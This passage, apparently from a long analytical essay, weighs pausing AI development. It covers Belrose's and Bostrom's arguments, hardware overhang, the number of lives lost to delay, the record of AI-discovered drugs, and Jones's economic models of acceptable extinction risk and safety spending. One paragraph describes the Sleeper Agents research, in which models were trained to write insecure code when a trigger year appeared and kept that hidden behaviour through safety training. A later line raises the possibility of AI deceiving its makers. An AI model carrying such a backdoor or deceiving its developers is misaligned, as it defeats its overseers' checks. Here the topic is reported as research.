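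Belrose's point about feedback is a good reason not to pause too early, but it doesn't rule out pausing later. Models are now far more capable than GPT-4, so a pause today would leave researchers with much better systems to study. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts from a similar premise and finds a late pause attractive. He expects safety work to go fastest once developers have a system capable of artificial general intelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because they can then study the system itself.

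Her optimism about training has held up less well. She wrote that if an AI secretly planned to kill people, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) would almost surely make the plan less likely. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained models to write insecure code when a prompt gave a particular year, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. Because they planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment doesn't show that such plans arise by themselves.

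Belrose also applies different standards to the two sides. She says supporters of a pause must make it "clear" that the benefits would significantly outweigh the costs, but she asks readers only to agree that her own predictions are plausible, and concedes that some are probably wrong. A critic can say that if plausible harm is enough to reject a pause, it is also enough to reject more powerful AI. Rejecting a pause on that basis applies strong precaution to regulation, so Sunstein's objection defeats it too.

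### Bostrom's list of harms

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. He considers them "quite plausible" but cites no evidence for them. Most fall into five groups.

| Harm | How it would happen | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | People who call for a pause too early lose credibility, AI companies close ranks, and some campaigners become violent | Events since 2023 count against the loss of credibility |
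| Safety theatre | Companies spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers | Precedents in other industries |
| Military secrecy | Governments exempt national security, and AI work moves into the military | Mostly conjecture |
| Enforcement powers | Governments build a strong control apparatus and slide towards totalitarianism | Precedents for limited controls; conjecture about a long pause |
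| Sudden jump | Chips and algorithms improve during the pause, and developers exploit them all at once when it ends | A measured trend in chips; conjecture about the danger |

Bostrom worries that if people call for a pause, get none, and no catastrophe follows, nobody will listen to them next time. The 2023 letter calling for a pause is a partial test. Developers trained more powerful systems anyway and no catastrophe followed, yet support for slowing down did not collapse. By 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies were asking governments to prepare the tools for a joint slowdown. The test isn't conclusive, because support might have been higher without the letter, and it provides little evidence about violence.

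Other industries offer some evidence that precaution can lead to safety theatre. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar cite cases in which appeals to precaution led to costly overregulation, and others in which companies used precaution to get rid of competitors who couldn't afford the safety studies. Sunstein adds that European farmers invoked precaution against American rivals who grew genetically modified crops. These cases show that AI rules could go wrong in the same way, but not how often they would. Belrose predicted, more specifically, that safety research would slow down because governments would have to approve it in case it also made AI more capable.

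**Military secrecy.** A pause could plausibly exempt national security work. The rest of Bostrom's prediction requires military projects to grow as civilian ones shrink, receive less democratic oversight, and perhaps do worse safety work. He adds that talk of a pause could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify competition between states. All of this could happen, but armed forces are already interested in AI, and we can only guess how much a pause would add to that interest.

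Belrose thinks even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. She quotes Yudkowsky's proposal that governments be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Supporters of a pause can reply that states already restrict nuclear material and chemical weapons without creating a world dictatorship, and that large data centres are hard to hide. That is a good answer for a pause of a year or two, but a weaker one for a pause of several decades, since cheaper and smaller hardware would force inspectors to watch many more people.

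### How big would the jump be?

Of the five fears, only the fear of a sudden jump has usable numbers behind it. Belrose notes that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause of *t* years, the same budget would buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much computing power at the end. She calculates 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Researchers call the unused capacity a hardware overhang.

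The same formula gives much smaller increases for the short pauses that Bostrom favours. Computing power per dollar would rise by about 15% in six months, 32% in one year and 74% in two. Better algorithms would add to this if researchers kept working on them. Still, the overhang is a far stronger objection to a ten-year pause than to a one-year pause.

The forecast also assumes that chips keep improving at their past rate. A pause might slow that improvement by reducing demand from AI developers, though the trend Belrose cites began long before those developers were major customers. A government could try to prevent the jump by gradually raising the legal limit on training. Belrose answers that the computing power available to developers would still grow faster than it would have without a pause, and she doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule.

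A pause of this kind brings several years of chip improvements into use at once. The chips are no more powerful than they would have been without the pause, but there is less time to notice problems and fix them. Belrose considers this decisive because she attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden advances. Someone who expects gradual progress to be nearly as dangerous has less reason to fear the jump and more reason to value the extra years a pause provides. Bostrom adds that a pause gives society less practice at living with weaker AI systems. But people would still have the systems that existed before the pause, and could keep learning from them.

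The other entries on Bostrom's list are harder to measure. A pause might cause a recession, make people more hostile to one another, or prolong dangers from existing AI that better AI could reduce. Countries might accuse each other of cheating, work might move to less careful rivals, and a temporary pause might become permanent. Some of these are ways for a pause to fail rather than harms of a successful one, but they still matter because governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed. Bostrom also mentions a few possible benefits. Even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research and lead the world to prepare more seriously.

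### Putting both risks in the same calculation

The earlier inequality for comparing restriction with going ahead left out these side effects. To include the worst of them, let *q* be the probability that a restriction causes some other catastrophe as bad as the one it is supposed to prevent. Ignoring the small chance that both would happen, restriction now has the better expected value when

(*p* × *r* − *q*) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

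If AI has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people, a pause that halves that risk saves 80 million expected lives. If the pause also creates a 0.3% risk of a war that kills everyone, 24 million expected lives are lost to that risk, and the pause still saves a net 56 million before counting the deaths from delay. If the risk of such a war is 1.5%, the pause loses 40 million more expected lives than it saves, and would be a mistake even if the delay itself did no harm.

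Sunstein's argument shows that *q* belongs in the calculation, but it can't show whether *q* is 0.3% or 1.5%. Bostrom's list can't show that either, because its fourteen plausible harms might add up to very little or to more than the danger from AI.

The answer also depends on the kind of pause. When a leading company uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, Bostrom expects few of the listed harms, because nobody needs new enforcement powers and the pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most, so *r* is probably small as well. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. A worldwide prohibition with inspections might prevent secret military projects, but it has the greatest potential for tyranny. Bostrom also describes a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China are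 about level in AI development and both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, perhaps letting inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. That would need far less enforcement than a permanent ban, and if it lasted a year, chips would improve by only about a third.

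## What would delay cost in lives and benefits?

The figures used so far for *C*, the cost of restricting AI that would have been safe, were invented. Optimists who want a real estimate usually start from the number of people who die every day. If advanced AI could have saved them, each day of delay means that many preventable deaths.

In *The Costs of Caution* (2023), an essay about calls for a moratorium on AI development, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that about 150,000 people die every day and that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has only tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. AI that surpassed them could do the work of hundreds of millions, so a cure for cancer that someone had expected in 2200 might come within years. Piper still wanted AI development to go a lot slower because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe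 seemed too high, even though faster AI might be the best chance for Piper's grandparents, then in their nineties, to live more than a few more years.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that the unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He didn't estimate how many people AI would save or how likely it was to kill them. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen thought about the lives that AI might end. The second question is more damaging to his argument, because a slowdown could cause deaths, as he says, and still prevent ten times as many.

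In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett favours faster AI but would accept a year's delay if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a decade's delay that cut it by one point, because "nearly a billion people" would die whom AI-driven medicine might have saved.

Barnett also argues that people who fear AI should expect great benefits from it, since almost every extinction scenario assumes an AI that could also cure ageing. This is true of scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over, but less true of one Toby Tremlett raised in reply, in which people use AI to make a biological weapon. An AI could help with that long before it could cure ageing.

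### How much risk must a year's delay remove?

Barnett doesn't say where the line falls between the trade he accepts and the one he refuses, but the calculation is simple. According to Ritchie and Mathieu's regularly updated page, *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), 63 million people died in 2025, when the world's population was about 8.2 billion. Rounding to 170,000 deaths a day gives 62 million a year, or 0.76% of everyone alive.

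Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.76% of the population. Extinction would kill everyone, so each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to losing 1% of the population. The delay would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the risk by 0.76 points, for example from 5% to 4.24%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of 0.076 points would be enough.

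More generally, let *f* be the share of deaths that AI would prevent and *t* the length of the delay in years. The delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

*f* × *t* × 0.76 percentage points.

(Strictly, this should be multiplied by 1 − *p*, because cures save nobody if AI kills everyone. At a *p* of 2%, that only lowers 0.76 to 0.74.)

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even for a one-year delay | Break-even for a ten-year delay |
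|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| Half | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| A tenth | 0.076 points | 0.76 points |
| A hundredth | 0.0076 points | 0.076 points |

Delaying AI by a year to cut the risk by ten percentage points is worthwhile in every row. Even if AI would end all deaths, the reduction is 13 times what is needed to justify the delay. Delaying by a decade to cut the risk by one point is worthwhile if AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, but not if it would prevent half. The break-even share is about 13%, so Barnett's refusal makes sense only if AI would prevent a larger share of deaths than that.

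The size of the risk also limits what any delay can achieve. On LeCun's estimate, no delay can reduce the risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, so a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved if AI would prevent more than about 1.3% of deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 5% for 2100. If that were all extinction risk and AI would prevent all deaths, a year's delay would have to remove 15% of the risk to save as many lives as it lost. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to remove 1.5% of the risk.

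Barnett's beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it explain his position better than the death toll from delay does. By Barnett's method, someone who thinks a year's pause would reduce the risk by more than one percentage point should support the pause, even if they give no weight to future generations.

### Is it really a billion lives a decade?

At the 2025 rate, 630 million people would die in ten years. Ritchie and Mathieu expect annual deaths to keep rising as the world's population ages, but even if they climbed steadily to 74 million by 2035, the total for the decade would be about 690 million. "Nearly a billion" is therefore too high by more than a third. The total also includes deaths from war and accidents, which medicine can only partly prevent. This correction doesn't make the decade-long delay easier to justify, because the table already uses the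 lower death rate.

Population ageing will raise the break-even figure a little. The 0.76% is the crude death rate, the number of deaths in a year divided by the population. Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues (2025) studied how age structure and mortality at each age affect this rate. The rate reached a low of 0.75% in 2019, and demographers expect it to rise until 2050 even though people of any given age are becoming less likely to die.

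But ageing also means more of the people who die are very old. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at 80 or over, up from 17% in 1995. Suppose a new drug gives an 85-year-old five more years before something else kills them, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. Counted in years of life, preventing the 85-year-old's death is worth an eighth as much as preventing the average person's death from extinction, and the break-even for a year's delay falls from 0.76 to about 0.1 percentage points.

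If AI stopped ageing altogether, the 85-year-old could gain as many years as anyone else, and the figure would return to 0.76. The argument is therefore much stronger for an AI that stops ageing than for one that treats the diseases of old age one by one.

Deaths are only part of *C*. Piper pointed to the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, and Barnett expects AI to make billions of people richer. If everyone alive would give up 1% of their remaining life, or about five months out of 40 years, to have these benefits a year sooner, that would add a percentage point to the break-even, more than all the deaths do. Five months is a lot to give up for a one-year head start, so AI would have to improve life enormously to justify it. Still, an optimist who expects that much improvement can make a stronger argument from prosperity than from medicine.

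### What AI has done for medicine so far

Everything in the table depends on *f*, which nobody can measure for an AI that doesn't exist yet. The nearest evidence comes from drugs that companies have developed with help from current or older AI.

Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). AI has clearly shortened the early stages. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. Insilico went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, against the usual three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. If every other stage took as long as before, this would shorten a 15-year project by 10% to 23%.

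Such timelines need careful reading. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an earlier demonstration in which AI designed compounds that worked in cells. Critics objected that the demonstration's much-quoted timeline excluded the time spent developing the model, and that the researchers already knew a lot about the target.

The drugs then have to work in people. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports results from Jayatunga and colleagues, who looked at 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. The table compares these results with the usual success rates given in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* and with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rates quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

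| Trial phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual rate in the cancer review | Usual rate from the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: is it safe, and at what dose? | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 40–65% | About 70% |
| Phase 2: does it seem to work? | 4 of 10 (40%) | About 40% | About 33% |
| Phase 3: does it beat the alternative? | No count available | Not given | 25–30% |

At the FDA's rates, about 6% to 7% of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. If AI raised the phase 1 pass rate to 87.5% and changed nothing else, 7% to 9% would pass. A quarter more drugs would be a useful gain, but it would fall far short of ending disease.

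Even this gain is uncertain. The cancer review cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where a drug is less likely to prove unsafe. This could explain why the advantage disappears in phase 2, when researchers test whether the drug helps. But the phase 2 result comes from only ten drugs. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI drugs could already work much more often than usual, or much less.

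Individual results are just as mixed. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in a 71-patient phase 2a trial of rentosertib, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. The rise is larger than the roughly 80 millilitres that doctors consider the smallest meaningful change, but the trial was too small and short to show that patients live longer.

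Other candidates have done worse. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its workforce after its lead drug didn't work.

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib. In one trial, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% of those on an existing drug, and the FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. Approval would show that a drug designed partly with AI can pass every test,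 but it would do little to reduce deaths because psoriasis rarely kills.

An optimist can fairly object that all these drugs came from tools that are now several years old. A pill in phase 3 today was designed long before the current general models existed. The trial record is therefore weak evidence about what future AI could discover, but better evidence about the stages of drug development that faster discovery doesn't affect.

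### Do slow trials make delay cheaper?

Those stages take years. The FDA allows several months for phase 1, up to two years for phase 2 and one to four years for phase 3. Cancer drugs take 10.8 years on average to complete all three phases, according to the cancer review. Companies then have to manufacture the drug, and health systems have to deliver it.

In a comment on Barnett's essay, Charlie Guthmann argued that these delays undermine the claim about a billion lives. Drugs take a long time to develop mostly for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Researchers had been working on GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for diabetes and obesity, for about half a century. Guthmann estimated that approval would take at least seven years even if AI invented a drug instantly, so an AI that arrived in 2030 would make little difference to patients until the early 2040s. He added that many people die because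 they smoke, drink or overeat, even though they know they shouldn't.

The point about smoking and drinking lowers *f*. The point about slow trials is weaker than it looks, because a long wait for cures hardly changes how many people die from a delay in AI, only when they die. Suppose AI arrives in 2030 and its cures reach patients in 2042. If AI arrives a year later and everything else moves back with it, the cures reach patients in 2043 and another year's worth of people die.

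Delay does less harm only if part of the wait for new treatments would have happened anyway. If hospitals and drug factories couldn't handle the treatments before 2043 whatever happened to AI, a year's delay would cause no additional deaths. The same is true if ordinary research would have found the cures by then. In practice, some preparation could continue during a pause and some would have to wait for the AI, so each year of delay would probably set medicine back by less than a year.

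AI might shorten the trials themselves by predicting how a drug behaves in the body so reliably that regulators accept smaller trials, or none. But regulators would have to trust the predictions before checking them in people, and the safety debate is about whether anyone can trust very capable AI. If an AI might be deceiving its makers, a regulator has good reason to insist on a full trial.

### Could narrow medical AI do the job?

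If AI built only for medicine could deliver the cures, governments could restrict general systems and lose much less. Guy Raveh suggested this in reply to Barnett, arguing that developers could slow down large language models while speeding up tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Wood's proposal to fund experiments on ageing mice has a similar aim.

The break-even for a pause on general AI should count only the deaths that general AI would prevent but narrow AI wouldn't. If general AI would prevent half of all deaths and narrow AI alone could prevent a fifth, the break-even for a year's delay falls from 0.38 to 0.23 points.

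Barnett thinks narrow AI would achieve far less than that. He argues that medicine depends on a whole economy. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners needed other industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general AI agents, which can replace workers in many jobs, to do much more for health than AlphaFold, and he doubts that better medical AI alone could reverse ageing or cure cancer. He also thinks general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without losing some of the benefit.

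The drug trials give him some support. Companies have had specialised AI for years, and it has sped up the search for drug candidates but hasn't yet improved their odds of success in phase 2. But his MRI example suggests that general AI would also take a long time to transform medicine, because it too would have to build new industries first. And he has no evidence that general agents would reverse ageing, only a plausible reason to think they have a better chance.

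Another weakness of Raveh's proposal is that narrow AI can still be dangerous. An AI that understood viruses well enough to design vaccines might also help someone design a virus that could cause a pandemic. A government that exempted medical AI from a pause would still need safeguards for it.

### Is delaying a cure a form of killing?

The break-even calculation treats a death that AI causes and a death that AI would have prevented as equally bad, which many people would reject. A factory that releases a carcinogen kills the people who get cancer from it, but hardly anyone would say that a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure has killed the patients who needed it. Few people call drug regulators murderers either, although some patients die waiting for an approval.

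A defender of Andreessen can reply that a ban differs from retirement because a ban uses force. Someone who forces a surgeon at gunpoint to abandon an operation is responsible for the patient's death, and a government that forbids companies to develop a cure also uses force. This is a good answer as long as the operation threatens nobody else. If it might kill everyone in the hospital, stopping it could be justified even though the patient would die. Anyone who calls the ban "murder" is assuming that the AI would have been safe, which is the point in dispute.

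The distinction can go into the calculation as a weight. If killing someone is ten times as bad as failing to save them, and AI would end all deaths, a year's delay is justified if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.076 percentage points, instead of the 0.76 required if the two are equally bad. The weight makes no difference to someone who thinks delay wouldn't lower the risk at all, which is close to Barnett's view.

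## How much extinction risk do growth models accept?

Break-even calculations based on deaths leave out most of the value of higher incomes. To weigh income against survival, economists look at what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they spend $10 million and save one life on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The US government generally uses $10 million when it sets health and safety rules, according to Gilson (2026).

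The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in revised form as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He wanted to know how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for much faster economic growth. He imagines a social planner, who decides for the whole world and tries to maximise total well-being over time.

### When should the planner switch AI off?

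In Jones's simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate *g* for each year that AI runs, but in each of those years AI also has a probability δ of killing everyone. When the planner switches AI off, growth stops and people keep the consumption they have reached. (To simplify the mathematics, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.)

Let *u*(*c*) be the utility, or well-being, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption *c*, with death counted as zero. Let *u*′(*c*) be the extra utility from one more dollar. Running AI for another year has a cost and a benefit:

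- Everyone dies with probability δ, an expected loss of δ × *u*(*c*) per person.
- Consumption rises by *g* × *c* dollars, which adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*) to each person's utility.

The planner keeps AI running while the benefit is larger than the cost. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the point at which to stop:

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. He puts average American consumption at about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 today. The planner should therefore switch AI on only if *g* is more than six times δ. If AI brings 10% growth, the yearly risk has to be below 1.67%.

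As people get richer, *v* rises, because another dollar matters less and another year of life is worth more. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much.

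When γ is above 1, these shrinking gains add up to a finite total, so utility has a ceiling. If a year of life today has a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. Unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now at γ = 2, and a twelfth better at γ = 3.

Jones tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are "completely made up". At 1%, *g*/δ is 10, so AI should run until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, *v* is 6 + ln *c* at γ = 1, and it reaches 10 when people consume 55 times as much as now. At γ = 2, *v* is 7*c* − 1, and it reaches 10 at only 1.57 times today's consumption.

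| Risk aversion | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner stops at once for any γ.

US income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. A planner with log utility would accept a one-in-three chance of human extinction for three times that increase. The same planner would accept more total risk from a safer AI. If the yearly risk were 0.5%, the planner would run AI for 140 years, until people consumed about 1.2 million times as much as today, and accept a 50% chance of extinction. This is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to rely on log utility when the possible gains are so large.

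The rule also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much AI risk to accept. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept at most 0.77%. Jones makes this point in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), and adds that if the entrepreneurs who build AI tolerate more risk than the average person, they may take gambles that most people would refuse.

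Jones chose 10% growth to be generous to AI, since the US economy has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks that people still have to do, will delay faster growth. The dangers may arrive before that growth does, because someone could use an AI that excels only at software to hack a virology lab. In the simulations Jones presented in February 2026, growth could explode, "but slowly". The early years of AI might therefore combine slow growth with high risk. If AI raised growth to only 4% at first, the planner should refuse any yearly risk above 0.67%.

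### What one-time risk would be worth taking?

In Jones's richer model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Adoption carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, and people may also live longer. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which adopting AI is still the better choice.

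Jones calculated cutoffs for an AI that leaves the death rate at 1% a year and for one that halves it, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table also includes a cutoff for a smaller medical gain, calculated with his formula.

| Risk aversion | Cutoff if AI only raises growth | Cutoff if AI also cuts mortality by a tenth | Cutoff if AI also halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
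| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 40% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 6.8% | 26.5% |

Greater wealth hardly changes the acceptable extinction risk when utility is bounded. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite immediately. This raises the cutoff from 4.9% to only 7.1% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 2.6% at γ = 3.

Infinite consumption raises the utility of a year from 6 to 7, so if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now, the planner should accept a one in seven, or 14%, risk of extinction. But ordinary growth would raise utility part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

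Longer life has no such ceiling, and its benefit is measured in years of life, as is the loss from extinction. Jones's planner gives each year 1% less weight than the one before, and the 1% annual death rate lowers the weight by about another 1%. A life whose yearly value stays constant is then worth 50 times its first year, or 67 times if mortality falls to 0.5%. If longer life were AI's only benefit, the planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction to get it, because a 75% chance of 67 is worth about the same as a certain 50. Medical advances therefore account for most of the 26.5% and 29% cutoffs.

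This makes the optimist's case depend on what AI does for health. The Forecasting Research Institute experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. If all of that were extinction risk, it would be slightly above the cutoff for an AI that only made people richer, but well below the cutoff for one that halved mortality. Even an AI that cut deaths by a tenth would be worth the risk. But nobody has yet shown that an AI-designed drug can lower a country's death rate.

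Jones also compares AI with a world that never gets these benefits. If ordinary medicine would halve mortality in 50 years without AI, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 29% to about 20%. The planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which Jones notes many people would reject.

### Does caring about the future make people more cautious?

People who give great weight to future generations usually worry most about extinction. In Jones's model, giving the future more weight does lower the acceptable extinction risk for an AI that brings infinite wealth but no medical progress. When he lowers the discount rate, the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it would fall to zero if the planner did not discount.

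If AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate has the opposite effect. It raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because people in every future generation would live longer and the planner now cares about far more of them. By this reasoning, someone who cares deeply about the distant future should accept up to a 91% risk of extinction.

The 91% comes from an extreme case. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He also chooses a discount rate so low that total welfare in the future with AI is close to infinite. In a simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who doesn't discount future welfare would then accept an extinction risk of up to 50%.

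Jones later gave lower cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The cutoff is "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3 if AI only raises growth, and about 25% if it also halves mortality. The 25% cutoff holds even when the planner gives future generations full weight.

A 25% risk is still startling for a planner who cares about every generation to accept, and this figure also depends on the assumption that mortality never falls without AI. If ordinary medicine could achieve the same reduction in mortality within a century, a planner who accepted AI would be putting every later century at risk to avoid one century of shorter lives.

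### How risk-averse are people?

The cutoffs fall steeply between γ = 1 and γ = 2, so the true value of γ matters a great deal. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) say most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, and they treat 1.5 as realistic. Jones doesn't report a cutoff for γ = 1.5, but his formula gives about 10% for an AI that raises growth but doesn't improve health.

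Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are far lower. They also leave out gains in lifespan, and compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% under AI, at a discount rate of 3%. Their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction at γ = 1, but only 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and about 0.001% at γ = 2. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are lower than Jones's mainly because their model values life much more highly. They set utility to zero at the lowest consumption on which a person can survive, and their results correspond to people now consuming about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, and people pay far less than that to avoid danger. If a year of life were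 worth six times consumption and nothing else changed, Growiec and Prettner's cutoff would be about 16% instead of 0.28%. Jones's figures are therefore the better guide, although they give more support to optimists.

Growiec and Prettner also expect the outcome to depend on the risk aversion of a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, rather than that of the average person. They think these leaders' public record suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. If so, the leaders may act as if γ were 1, even though most of the people they put at risk have a higher γ.

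### How much should society pay to make AI safer?

Jones then asked what society should spend on reducing the risk if AI goes ahead anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year if the money could remove the whole risk.

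Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity to avoid the disease. He concedes that this may not have been the right amount, so the comparison mainly shows that societies will make large sacrifices to prevent deaths.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the risk, but spending may not remove it. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a decade, and safety spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

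Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations. He varied the initial risk from 0% to 2%, the portion of it that spending could eliminate from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in a third. Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations. When he counted a future population the size of today's, the average rose to 18.4%.

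In the simulations where the best level of spending was zero, the risk was low and safety work was ineffective. Under the baseline assumptions about effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 0.24%. An optimist who shares LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% can therefore reject all of the spending without disputing the value of life, but one who puts the risk at 1% would have to argue that the money would achieve very little.

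Actual spending is far below these levels. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a syndicated New York Times article from 2025, reports an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. One percent of US GDP is about $300 billion. Jones doesn't explain how anyone could spend that much well, and the effectiveness of safety work is the weakest number in his model. But spending could grow many times over before reaching even 0.1% of GDP.

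### Why the two results are consistent

Accepting a 29% chance of extinction is consistent with spending 15.8% of GDP to reduce a 1% chance by a third. A patient with a fatal illness might accept an operation with a 20% chance of death because the alternative is worse, and still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could lower that chance to 19%, because an extra percentage point of survival is so valuable.

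Jones likewise compares risky AI with no AI to get his cutoffs, and with slightly safer AI to get his spending figures. He calls the two questions "complementary" and uses the same $10 million value of a life to answer both. (His later paper divides this by a newer consumption figure of $56,000 a year, which makes a life worth about 180 years of consumption.) A high value of life makes greater wealth a poor reason to risk extinction but longer life a good one, and it makes almost any effective safety measure worth its price.

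An optimist who cites Jones's 29% to justify launching AI should therefore also support far more safety spending than now exists. Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to build can't rely on the spending figures alone, because they are calculated on the assumption that somebody will build it.

### What changes if the planner can wait?

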